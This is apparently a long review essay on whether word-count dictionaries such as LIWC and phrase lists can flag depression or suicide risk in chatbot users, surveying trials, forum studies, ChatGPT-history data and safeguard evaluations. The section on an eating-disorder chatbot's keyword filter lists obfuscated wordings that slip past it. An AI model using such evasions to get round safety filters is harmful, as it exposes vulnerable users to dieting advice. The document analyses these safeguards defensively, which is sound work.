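If depression has a stable effect on language, that effect should appear whatever a person writes about. O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*. They recruited Australian adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, and excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the previous six months or was in extreme distress. Of the 218 people in the final sample, 75% were women and 93% had received a diagnosis of mental illness.

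Over nine weeks in late 2021, the participants wrote up to 19 texts across eight tasks and filled in the PHQ-9 every two weeks. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of four task orders, not to a treatment, so that the order of the tasks wouldn't distort the results. They corrected the spelling and scored the texts on 113 LIWC-22 categories, leaving out the four proprietary summary measures because those weren't transparent.

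The 113 categories and eight tasks gave 904 correlations with depression to test. If none were real, about 45 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. O'Dea and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests in each task. The last column shows the correlations that remained significant.

| Task | Times | Average words per text | Categories correlated with depression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
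| Recent text message | 5 | 65 | None |
| Imagined social media post | 4 | 62 | Power 0.27, sadness 0.26, "we" words −0.26 |
| Diary about the day's mood | 3 | 94 | None |
| Essay on deepest feelings | 3 | 223 | None |
| Description of oneself | 1 | 197 | Cognition 0.25, tentative words 0.25, negative tone 0.23 |
| Description of friends | 1 | 167 | "Want" words 0.27 |
| Description of a picture | 1 | 79 | None |
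| Letter from a holiday | 1 | 117 | None |

No category passed in more than one task, and I-usage didn't pass in any. The essay on people's deepest feelings had no passing categories, though it seems the most likely place to find signs of depression. Two of the three results for self-descriptions disappeared when the researchers removed outliers.

People did the social media task four times. The correlation for sadness words was 0.18 the first time, then 0.08, 0.21 and 0.05, and none of the four was significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlation reached the 0.26 in the table only when the researchers combined all of each person's posts.

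Combining the texts from all eight tasks gave a partly different list. Positive tone had the strongest correlation, at −0.32, although it hadn't passed in any single task. Cognition words and "we" words remained, while power, sadness and "want" words dropped out. Machine-learning models that used many categories at once explained at most 8% of the variance in depression scores. The model for the combined texts was off by 3.9 points on average, on a scale where scores from 10 to 14 indicate "moderate" symptoms.

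### How much the trial can rule out

The trial is strong evidence against a large, consistent marker but weak evidence against a small one. O'Dea and colleagues planned the sample size to detect correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, and the smallest correlation that remained significant after their correction was 0.21. They would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.13 for I-usage, so the result is compatible with the meta-analyses.

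The choice of participants may also have weakened the correlations. Nearly everyone had symptoms, so there was less variation in depression for word use to track. If u is the standard deviation of symptoms in the selected sample divided by that in the full population, a correlation of r in the population becomes

r′ = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

O'Dea's participants had a standard deviation of 4.1 points on the PHQ-9 at the start. For a rough comparison, Di Matteo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression*, recruited 112 adults in Canada without screening them for mental illness. The 86 who provided enough data had a standard deviation of 5.5 on the similar PHQ-8. The ratio of the two standard deviations, u, is therefore about 0.75. A correlation of 0.13 would fall to 0.10, but one of 0.4 would still be about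 0.31, large enough for the trial to detect. The narrow range of scores can help explain why I-usage didn't pass, but it probably doesn't explain why there was no strong marker.

*Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* also found no significant link between I-usage and severity among people already diagnosed. Their narrow range of severity might explain this, but so might their language, Korean, which often omits pronouns.

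A wider range of symptoms doesn't guarantee clearer results either. Di Matteo and colleagues had phones record 15 seconds of surrounding sound about every five minutes for two weeks. They ran 268 tests between LIWC categories and questionnaires, and only one passed their strict correction for multiple testing, a correlation of 0.41 between death words and depression. But death words made up 0.16% of the speech, or about seven words for a typical participant, and some may have come from other people or the television.

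O'Dea and colleagues also caution that participants wrote fewer than 300 words for most tasks and knew that researchers would read their texts, and that comparing depressed people with people who have no symptoms might give different results. A gate may well involve that easier comparison, but it would usually have less text than the trial did, and the spelling would not be corrected.

### Sad stories and happy stories

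O'Dea's tasks differed in topic, format, length and imagined reader. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) used much more similar tasks in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*. They randomly assigned university students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, while listening to matching music. The analysis covered 457 students who wrote more than 40 words.

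In the sad stories, students with more depressive symptoms used more words with a negative tone (a correlation of 0.17) and more first-person singular pronouns (0.15). In the happy stories, the correlations were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. The difference between conditions was barely statistically significant for both measures (p = 0.036 and 0.037). Tuck and colleagues tested four measures, so the contrast needs replication.

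*Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Students recalled negative and positive memories, and those with depression used more first-person singular pronouns only when recalling negative ones. However, they used more negative words for both kinds of memory, so negative words may depend less on the topic than Tuck's results suggest.

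In the sad stories, students whose symptoms were one standard deviation above average had an I-usage about 0.6 percentage points higher, which is less than one extra "I" in a 120-word story. The topic had a much larger effect, with I-usage averaging 10.5% in the sad stories and 8.3% in the happy ones. A gate with a fixed threshold would therefore respond more to the assigned topic than to how depressed the students were.

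Tuck and colleagues suggest that depression may be harder to detect on social media than researchers had believed, because people often post about good experiences. It may also be hard to detect in much of what people write to chatbots. Tackman and colleagues found no link between depression and I-usage in impersonal communication, and many messages to chatbots, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet, are impersonal.

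The correlations may also depend on the medium and the reader. *Fabla* compared spoken and typed diaries and found correlations with depression of 0.31 for first-person pronouns and 0.29 for negative emotion words in speech, but no significant ones in typed text. None of the results passed a correction for 36 tests, so this is only tentative evidence, but it is relevant to chatbots because people mostly type to them. O'Dea and colleagues cite a study of text messages in which people with more depressive symptoms used more first-person pronouns, but only with close contacts. They also cite a study in which a model built on Facebook posts performed poorly on text messages by the same people.

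### Better results from social media

The most favourable evidence comes from models with far more text per person. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, studied 683 emergency-department patients who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. For each of the 114 patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression, the researchers selected about five without one. They used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, so the model couldn't simply detect people discussing their diagnosis.

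The model had an AUROC of 0.69, which rose to 0.72 when Eichstaedt and colleagues used posts from the six months just before the diagnosis, for patients with enough posts. This is a useful signal from people's ordinary writing, without a questionnaire. But every patient in the main analysis had written at least 500 words, and the average was about 15,000 for patients without depression and 20,000 for those with it. A recorded diagnosis can also reflect a patient's own account of past depression, so the model wasn't necessarily detecting a current episode.

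This result came from a predictive model that used individual words, two-word phrases and 200 topics that software had derived from the posts. The model didn't use the LIWC dictionaries, which Eichstaedt and colleagues ran separately to help describe how the two groups differed. Nine of 73 dictionaries had a significant association with a later diagnosis, including first-person singular pronouns (a standardized coefficient of 0.19) and sadness (0.17). These associations agree with the meta-analyses, but they don't show how well a dictionary-based gate would have identified the patients.

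A fairer comparison uses the same people and posts for each method. *Head versus heart* did this with Facebook users and reports the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores:

| Information used | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Age and gender only | 0.253 |
| Words and phrases | 0.209 |
| Topics | 0.274 |
| LIWC categories | 0.283 |
| BERT, an early language model | 0.312 |

Here LIWC did nearly as well as BERT, so the dictionaries weren't the main obstacle. The posts themselves may have contained limited information about depression. But age and gender alone did almost as well as either. On Twitter, Kelley and colleagues found that a model with age, gender and scrambled text scores explained 3.9% of the variance in depression, compared with 4.5% when the text scores were real. Newer language models may extract more information from the same posts than BERT did. The LIWC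 figure also comes from a model that weighs many categories at once, which is harder to follow than a rule that flags too many sadness words.

Another way to isolate the dictionaries' contribution is to add their scores to a model that already has other information about each person. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) did this with five English and Chinese datasets in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*. They compared real LIWC scores with substitutes, including real scores shuffled between participants, a kind of control that Kreindler's customer-service experiment lacked. They found limited evidence that LIWC reliably improved depression classification, though they still consider it useful for interpreting language. One co-author, Ryan Boyd, helped develop LIWC-22, so hostility to the program is unlikely to explain the finding.

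### When the labels come from the posts

Some published results look far better than these. Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, pooled 36 studies and found a correlation of 0.63. But the average was 0.47 in the 16 studies that used an established questionnaire or diagnostic framework, and 0.72 in the other 20, many of which relied on statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Even 0.47 is probably too high, because Phiri and colleagues used only the best-performing model when a study compared several.

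Identifying depression cases from people's posts makes the task partly circular. People who announce a diagnosis online probably write about depression more than people who hide it, so a model can learn to recognise the subject instead of the illness. In Kelley and colleagues' sample, a model identified users who mentioned depression-related keywords with an AUROC of 0.83, but the same kind of model identified users who scored above a questionnaire's cutoff with an AUROC of about 0.57. Only half of the users who mentioned the keywords were above that cutoff. A gate's developers could easily make the same mistake by testing it on messages from a depression forum.

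### Size, specificity and context in a gate

More text might strengthen a weak signal somewhat. When Kelley and colleagues raised the minimum from 43 words per user to 500, the variance their model explained rose unevenly from 1% to 3.4%. That is still far too little to say much about one person, and a gate that requires 500 words will miss many short conversations. *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics* argues that Twitter data will never be good enough for individual predictions.

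The lack of specificity is easier to handle, because designers can describe the score as a rough sign of distress and choose a response that would also suit someone who is anxious or having a bad week.

Context is a harder problem, because a gate can't control what people write about. It could compare sad stories only with other sad stories, but recognising them would probably take a language model that could also assess the writer's distress. Another option is to give everyone the same prompt. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* describes promising results from AI analysis of answers to direct questions about mental state. Even then, the choice of question matters. In O'Dea's trial, writing about their deepest feelings left participants more tired, more agitated and less content each time, and the essays still contained no reliable marker of depression.

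## Suicidality: what word counts detect and what they fail to predict

A gate for suicide risk could recognise open statements such as "I want to die", infer unmentioned suicidal thoughts from the style of a message about something else, or predict whether the writer will attempt suicide in the coming weeks or months. A system that does one of these well may be useless for the others, though people often call all three "detecting suicide risk". People can have suicidal thoughts without ever acting on them, or attempt suicide without having written anything about it beforehand.

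### Recognising open statements

Word lists are best suited to recognising open statements of suicidal thoughts, because many people use the same few phrases. *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* (Lao, Lane and Suominen, 2022) describes a gate of this kind on Reddit. Searching the site for "suicide" or "kill myself" brought up a post about where to find support, but searching for "self-harm", "depression" or "anorexia" didn't. Such a rule is easy to understand and extend, but it covers only the phrases someone has thought to include.

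LIWC's developers didn't design it to detect suicidality. It has a category for death, but people use death words for many reasons. *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* applied LIWC to Reddit posts that trained experts had annotated, and found that death words became false predictors when they occurred with apostrophes, even in high-risk forums. The study describes raw LIWC scores as not reliable enough and analyses the categories in pairs instead.

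In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) say that LIWC has low content validity for suicidal ideation, meaning that its categories don't cover the range of ways people express it. They offer the Suicide Risk Lexicon as an alternative and report that it has outperformed LIWC. The lexicon contains words and phrases for 49 risk factors, including direct self-injury and hopelessness. A language model helped produce the first version, which clinicians then checked. A gate built on this lexicon would be as readable as one built on LIWC, so a designer who wants transparency doesn't have to use general-purpose categories.

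Low and colleagues also propose a simple check for any detector, which is to run it on phrases that experts consider typical of the problem and count how many it recognises. An eating-disorder detector, for example, can score high overall and still miss the word "anorexia" if that word is rare in the test data.

Indirect statements are harder to detect, for language models as well as word lists. In a small pilot by Keskin, Google's 2025 language model Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to "I wonder about death lately" by describing the biology and culture of dying. A list that included "death" would have flagged the sentence, but it would also have flagged many questions about funerals.

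### Absolutist words

By the end of 2021, researchers had published at least 75 studies of language and suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They linked suicidal thoughts with intensifiers and superlatives, and suicidal behaviour with more pronouns and fewer modifiers, among other features. This difference is one reason not to assume that a sign of suicidal thoughts also predicts an attempt.

The best-known stylistic marker is the use of absolutist words, such as "always" and "totally", which leave no room for nuance. Cognitive therapists have long associated all-or-nothing thinking with depression and suicidal thoughts. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, tested whether it shows up in writing. They made a list of 19 absolutist words, checked by five clinical psychologists and linguists, and used LIWC to count them in posts of at least 100 words by more than 6,400 members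 of 63 internet forums. They subtracted common false matches such as "not completely", "almost completely" and "hello everyone".

| Forums | Average share of absolutist words | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control (general, asthma, diabetes, cancer) | 0.97% | 0.85 |
| Anxiety | 1.45% | 0.97 |
| Depression | 1.45% | 1.00 |
| Suicidal ideation | 1.80% | 1.04 |
| Recovery from depression or suicidal ideation | 1.31% | 0.95 |

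The pattern is impressive for such a short list. The control forums had nearly the same absolutist scores despite covering different subjects, so the score probably doesn't just reflect the topic. The result for suicide forums also held when Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone left out each of the four forums in turn.

But the published effect sizes make the marker look far more useful for judging individuals than it is. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report a Cohen's d of 4.56 between the suicide and control forums. If that described individual members, the two groups would hardly overlap. The averages and standard deviations in the table imply a d of about 0.9. The larger figure appears to come from the formula 2t ÷ √df (t is the test statistic and df its degrees of freedom) with a df of about 29, which is close to the number of forums compared (35) and far below the number of members (3,867).

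Other figures in the same study support this reading, because two of the reported d values can't be on the same scale. The suicide and recovery forums differ by 0.49 percentage points, with a reported d of 0.50. The suicide and depression forums differ by less, 0.35 points, but the reported d is 1.71.

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random member of a suicide forum would have a higher absolutist score than a random control member about 73% of the time, and a higher score than a random member of a depression forum about 60% of the time. In a 100-word post, the average difference between the suicide and control forums is less than one absolutist word.

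The recovery forums also pose a problem for a gate. Their members felt they were not currently depressed, and they used more positive emotion words than any other group in the comparison. Yet their absolutist scores were closer to those of the depression forums than to those of the controls. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone suggest that absolutist thinking may be a lasting vulnerability, which would interest a therapist, but a gate has to measure how someone is doing now.

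Death words separated the suicide forums from the controls much more clearly than absolutist words did (d = 8.08, on the same inflated scale), as expected in forums about suicide. Negative emotion words were about as common in the suicide forums as in the depression forums, and less common than in the anxiety forums. A gate that treated more negative emotion words as a sign of greater suicide risk would therefore have ranked these groups wrongly.

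### Style when the writer isn't discussing suicide

To test whether writing style reveals unspoken thoughts, researchers have to remove the messages about those thoughts. Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury*, using 66,786 Reddit posts by 992 people who said they had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable emotions and self-harm. Trained raters looked for posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury. The researchers set those posts aside and compared each person's average LIWC-22 scores in the remaining posts with how often the person had disclosed these experiences.

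| Category | Correlation with recent suicidality |
| --- | --- |
| I-usage | 0.16 |
| Negative emotion | 0.14 |
| Anger | 0.13 |
| Sadness | 0.12 |
| Absolutism | 0.11 |
| Swearing | 0.11 |
| Anxiety | 0.05 (not significant) |

Entwistle and colleagues ran 64 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, but they found 17, so some of these links are probably real. But the links are about as weak as those between I-usage and depression, even though people wrote an average of 67 posts each. Everyone in the sample reported the same disorder, so the correlations might be different among ordinary chatbot users.

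The study also followed changes over time, which might be more useful to a gate that monitors a conversation. In the week before people disclosed recent suicidality, their sadness scores rose by 0.19 percentage points, or about one extra sadness word in every 500. Swearing rose too, and anxiety words had already risen a week earlier. But in the week before self-injury without suicidal intent, sadness scores fell, which is the opposite of the change that a gate designed to detect rising sadness would look for.

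These trends are averages calculated by looking back from 159 known disclosures. A gate has to predict, and the analysis doesn't show how often someone's sadness score rises without a disclosure following. The researchers included only people who posted in at least two of the three weeks after the event, which excluded anyone who died at that point. Most of the events were suicidal thoughts or feelings, not attempts.

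Smaller studies of speech give even less support to a general marker. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* used recordings averaging 71 words, closer to the length of a chat message. Veterans with and without suicidal thoughts didn't differ significantly in their use of positive or negative emotion words. They differed in a few other features, such as references to family, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

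*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* found that the word categories useful for detecting suicide risk depended on the interviewer's question. In answers to one question, each extra percentage point of anger words multiplied the odds of suicide risk by 2.91, though the confidence interval ran from 1.22 to 8.55. In answers to another, anxiety words were associated with lower risk.

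### Who decides that a writer is at risk?

A study's labels limit what it can show, and researchers rarely know what happened to the people whose posts they analyse. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone used forum membership as the label and checked that posters presented themselves as typical members of the community, but couldn't verify their identities. Lao and colleagues point out that some people visit suicide forums because they are worried about a friend or relative.

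Ratings by people who read the posts are more specific. Lao and colleagues used the University of Maryland Suicidality Dataset, which includes 866 people who had posted on SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts. Mental health experts rated 245 of them as being at no, low, moderate or severe risk, and paid online workers rated the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored 0.81 and the workers 0.55. But experts who agree may still be wrong, and there was no outcome data to check their ratings against.

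Lao and colleagues trained three models on LIWC scores and readability measures to separate people rated at any risk from those rated at none. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.68. The most accurate model classified 75% of the test users correctly, but labelling everyone "at risk" would have achieved 70%, because 125 of the 178 test users had that label. The other two models were less accurate than this baseline. No feature reliably separated the four levels of risk in both the expert-rated and worker-rated groups, so a gate couldn't rely on higher scores to identify the most urgent cases.

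Four measures did distinguish people at some risk from those at none in both groups: first-person singular pronouns, negations, and two of LIWC's proprietary summary measures, authenticity and clout. Setting a threshold would still be hard, as the pronoun result shows. Average I-usage was 7.1% among people whom the experts rated at risk and 6.7% among people whom the online workers rated at *no* risk.

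Labels become even less precise when researchers copy them from people to posts. Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, describe their entry in the CLPsych 2024 shared task, a contest in which research teams used the Maryland data to find the passages that support a person's risk rating. They trained a classifier on individual posts and gave every post its author's rating, so a severe-risk user's post about a video game would count as a severe-risk text.

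Preiss and Chen selected nine LIWC-22 features whose averages rose with each level of risk, including sadness, negative tone and certainty. They added these scores to the posts they gave to MentalRoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained on mental health forums. Language models of this kind handle numbers poorly, so Preiss and Chen turned the scores into words. For example, a post with an above-average sadness score would begin with "High emotional sadness".

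The best version of the classifier assigned 51% of posts to the correct risk level. There were four equally common levels, so guessing would get 25%. That version included the LIWC features, but Preiss and Chen don't report how much the features improved it, and they call for tests that remove individual parts of the system. They also split the data by post rather than by person, so the classifier may have been trained on other posts by the same people it was tested on. Its accuracy could be lower than 51% for people whose posts it hasn't seen.

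Suicidal thoughts that people don't state outright are especially hard to label, and some researchers use artificial examples. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses a dataset of implicit suicidal ideation in which language models wrote the posts, following psychological theories, with human annotators involved in the process. A detector that does well on these posts recognises hidden distress as language models portray it based on those theories, but real people may express it differently or not at all.

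The studies' labels therefore determine which of the three tasks they can inform:

| Study | What counted as a case | Task it informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone | Posting in a suicide forum | Inference from style, mixed with open discussion of suicide |
| Lao and colleagues | A reader's rating of someone's posts | Recognition and inference combined |
| Preiss and Chen | The author's rating, copied to each post | Recognition and inference combined |
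| Entwistle and colleagues | Disclosures in the person's other posts | Inference from style |

None of them measures whether a system can predict an attempt.

### Word lists beside newer models

Published scores on suicide-related text give no simple ranking of dictionaries and newer methods. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* describes a neural network by Allen and colleagues that performed better with LIWC features than with GloVe, an older technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. *Mining Suicidal Ideation in Chinese Social Media* lists this 2019 system with an F1 score of 0.50 on Reddit posts and gives the same score for a system from that year that used BERT, but the two systems may not have been doing the same version of the task.

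Other comparisons appear to favour neural networks by a wide margin, but the scores can come from different tasks. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* lists a neural network with an F1 score of 92.6% on the Maryland data, from a test set of 13,920 posts. The best of Lao's models reached 65%, but Lao and colleagues classified 178 people. As with depression, a model can do well on posts just by detecting the topic, which is much easier than judging how much danger each person in a suicide forum is in.

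Newer language models should be better than a word list at telling "this commute is killing me" from a real disclosure, so designers have good reason to test one alongside any list. But they may still be unable to infer thoughts the writer never expressed. Testing whether either kind of system can do this requires asking the writers directly, with a clinical interview or an established questionnaire. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* came closer to this by labelling chats from a German crisis helpline with scores from a clinical scale of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. However, it compared a language model with a method based on word vectors, not with a psychological dictionary.

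### Predicting an attempt

Suicide and self-harm are hard to predict even with much better information than a few messages. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. The models mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registries, which can include diagnoses and earlier hospital visits. The outcomes were suicide deaths and hospital-treated self-harm, so these studies don't have the labelling problem of the Reddit research.

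| Outcome and type of study | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

In the cohort studies, which start with a group of people and look at what happens to them, the models missed more than half of those who later died or went to hospital. Most of the people the models flagged did neither, mainly because these outcomes are rare. Case-control studies, which start with people who have harmed themselves and choose others for comparison, tend to exaggerate accuracy.

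The low sensitivity is partly due to the choice of threshold. Where a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the top 5% of people. A lower threshold would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. They conclude that the machine learning models are no better than traditional risk scales, which guidelines already advise against using to decide who gets treatment.

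Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models, of which only 14 had been tested on separate data (external validation). Across 29 such tests, the median C index (equivalent to the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 in the original studies. They identified five models that performed well, two of which also gave risk estimates reasonably close to how often the outcome occurred.

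The reviewers agree that most of the research is poor. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every study that developed a model as being at high risk of bias, and Spittal and colleagues considered only three of their 53 studies to be at low risk. They disagree about what to compare a model with. Spittal and colleagues judge a model by whether its predictions are accurate enough to decide who gets treatment, and conclude that they aren't. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply that mental health services have limited resources and must set priorities, often by relying on a clinician's judgement alone. A modestly accurate model could improve on that if the clinician still assesses what each patient needs.

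That argument gives little support to an automatic gate. A chatbot usually has no medical history and no clinician to interpret the score, and its users aren't a group of psychiatric patients among whom attempts are relatively common. Text could still add information that health records lack, because it can change from day to day. To test this, researchers would need to score people's messages and then follow those people through hospital and death records, much as Eichstaedt and colleagues linked Facebook posts to later diagnoses of depression.

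Low and colleagues come closer to forecasting risk. They used the Suicide Risk Lexicon and the early parts of crisis-counselling conversations to predict which conversations would need emergency services because of imminent suicide risk. Mentions of lethal means, the police, depressed mood and anxiety helped to identify them, as did the person in crisis writing more than the counsellor. These interpretable features did predict a later event, but everyone had already contacted a crisis service, and the event was an emergency intervention rather than a suicide attempt. Someone who mentions lethal means to a counsellor is also disclosing the danger fairly openly.

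### What a gate can act on

A gate that recognises open statements about suicide doesn't need to predict attempts. If someone writes that they want to die, a caring reply and information about where to get help are appropriate whether or not that person would ever make an attempt. Similarly, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every hospital patient who has self-harmed, without first sorting patients by predicted risk. A list of phrases about suicide is a more sensible starting point for such a gate than LIWC's emotion categories, but its designers would have to measure how many disclosures it misses. Entwistle's team used keywords such as "feel suicidal" to select posts for its raters, so its count excluded any disclosures the keywords missed.

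A gate that infers suicidal thoughts from pronouns or absolutist words would need much stronger evidence than a correlation of 0.16, especially if an alarm has serious consequences for the user. A low score also doesn't mean the user is safe, since some people hide their intentions and others write about something else.

The alarm's wording also matters. A moderator can check the claim "This message mentions suicide" by reading the message, but a word count doesn't justify the prediction "This user is at high risk of suicide."

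## Chat logs and tests of word lists around chatbots

Most of the evidence so far comes from essays, interviews and social media. The most direct evidence on chatbot users is in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, by Neil Sehgal and colleagues. In spring 2026 they recruited 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a site that connects researchers with paid participants. The participants donated their ChatGPT histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and filled in the PHQ-8, on which 195 of them scored 10 or more.

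The higher-scoring group used 30.8 first-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words, compared with 25.3 in the other group (d = 0.29), a difference of about one "I" or "my" in every 180 words. They also used slightly more absolutist words, 4.3 per 1,000 against 3.7. Most of the pronoun gap remained after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and how much people used ChatGPT. First-person singular pronouns made up around 3% of both groups' words, far below the 8% to 10% in Tuck's sad and happy stories, probably because people mostly talk to ChatGPT about things other than themselves.

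The researchers then tried to identify the higher-scoring group from language alone. Their best classifier used the LIWC scores of the users' own messages and had an AUROC of 0.591, with a precision of 0.341 and a recall of 0.487. Applied to all 766 participants, those figures imply roughly this:

| | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | PHQ-8 below 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 184 | 279 |
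| Not flagged | 100 | 387 | 487 |
| Total | 195 | 571 | 766 |

The classifier missed about half of the people with at least moderate symptoms, and two in three of those it flagged were below the cutoff. Flagging people at random would have given a precision of about 25%, so the language scores added nine percentage points. Precision would differ in a population with a different base rate. Sehgal and colleagues call the classifier's performance insufficient for screening or triage.

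The other LIWC categories don't seem to have added much beyond the pronouns. If I-usage followed a bell curve in both groups, its d of 0.29 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58. Time of day separated the groups a little better than I-usage. People with higher scores had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others (d = 0.36).

### What the classifier may have picked up

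The LIWC category with the strongest link to a high PHQ-8 score was "she" and "he" words, with a correlation of 0.19, followed by references to women. The word "I" and anxiety words each had a correlation of 0.12, and sadness wasn't among the ten strongest categories. People with lower scores wrote more about work.

This difference seems to come at least partly from subject matter. Sehgal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the conversations, and it identified interpersonal problems in 4.4% of the higher-scoring group's conversations and 2.2% of the other group's. Someone who asks for advice about an argument with their sister will use "she" a lot, whether or not they're depressed. A gate built on these categories would tend to flag people with family trouble and miss depressed people who only ask about spreadsheets.

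The PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks, and recent messages might therefore be the most informative, so the researchers repeated the comparison for shorter periods before the survey. The last column shows the results for the share of conversations that GPT-4o-mini labelled as involving loneliness or isolation.

| Period | People | Extra first-person pronouns per 1,000 words | d, pronouns | d, loneliness |
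| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history | 766 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 90 days | 722 | 8.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 60 days | 714 | 7.3 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 30 days | 686 | 5.7 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 14 days | 638 | 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

In the last 14 days, the pronoun difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, although the raw gap was almost as large as over the whole history. Individual scores varied more over the shorter period. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 19 pronouns per 1,000 words over the whole history and about 30 over the two weeks. The typical participant had only seven conversations in those two weeks, so each person's score was much noisier. A gate that reacts to someone's current state has to work with even less text.

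The loneliness labels performed better than the pronoun count, which suggests that a model reading for content can extract more information from a short record. But nobody has clinically validated those labels, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't test how well the labels classify individuals.

The classifier sorted people by their symptoms over two weeks, typically using more than 100 conversations spread over about 13 months. The result counts against silently inferring depression from people's chat histories, but it does not test whether a list of explicit phrases can recognise a crisis message. Someone with a low PHQ-8 score can still write a message that openly mentions suicide, and most messages from a depressed person contain nothing urgent.

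### Phrase lists as gates

The lists that researchers have tested as gates around chatbots mostly contain explicit phrases about one danger. Like Reddit's rule for searches about suicide, they involve no category score and no claim about the writer's psychology. Test results for such a list therefore don't validate LIWC's sadness category or discredit LIWC.

One test followed the failure of Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took offline in 2023 after it gave users dieting advice. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) proposes several layers of protection for a chatbot of this kind. The simplest layer blocks any user message that matches a list of patterns before the chatbot can answer it. The patterns include "lose weight", "BMI" and any two- to four-digit number followed by "calories".

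The synthetic evaluation used 100 prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote, half of them unsafe requests about dieting. A small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, served as the chatbot.

| Safeguard | Unsafe prompts blocked, of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 |
| Strict instructions to the chatbot | 11 |
| Keyword list applied to the user's message | 26 |
| Language model judging the user's message | 47 or 50 |
| Language model judging the reply | 50 |
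| Chatbot judging its own reply in the same step | 50 |

The paper gives 47 in its text and 50 in its table for the judge of users' messages. The keyword list was fast and beat the strict instructions, but it let through nearly half of the unsafe requests. *Preventing Another Tessa* lists wording that could get past simple safeguards, such as "c@l0r!es" and "what helps someone slim down". A developer can add the first to a list fairly easily, but the second is harder to anticipate.

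The perfect scores in the table also deserve some suspicion, because the results don't include how many of the 50 safe prompts each safeguard blocked. A gate that blocked every prompt would also score 50 out of 50. One of the proposed patterns matches the word "deficit", so it would wrongly block a user who mentions having attention deficit disorder.

Tessa's failure was in its replies, and a crude list makes more sense for checking those. If a chatbot must never give anyone a calorie target, software can scan each reply for calorie numbers without working out what the user feels or intends. The paper recommends a final scan like this but doesn't test it separately.

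### Phrase lists against language-model judges

*DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) reports both precision and recall for lists that screen a model's replies. The test used replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large dataset of language-model answers that people had labelled for different kinds of harm. Luo and Laban chose phrases that strongly indicate each harm, such as "you don't have a choice" and "if you really loved me" for manipulation, and left out ambiguous words, including "manipulate" itself. The table compares the lists with a single language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

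| Harm in the reply | List: precision | List: recall | Judge: precision | Judge: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy violation | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Manipulation | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Discrimination | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Insults | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Psychological harm | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

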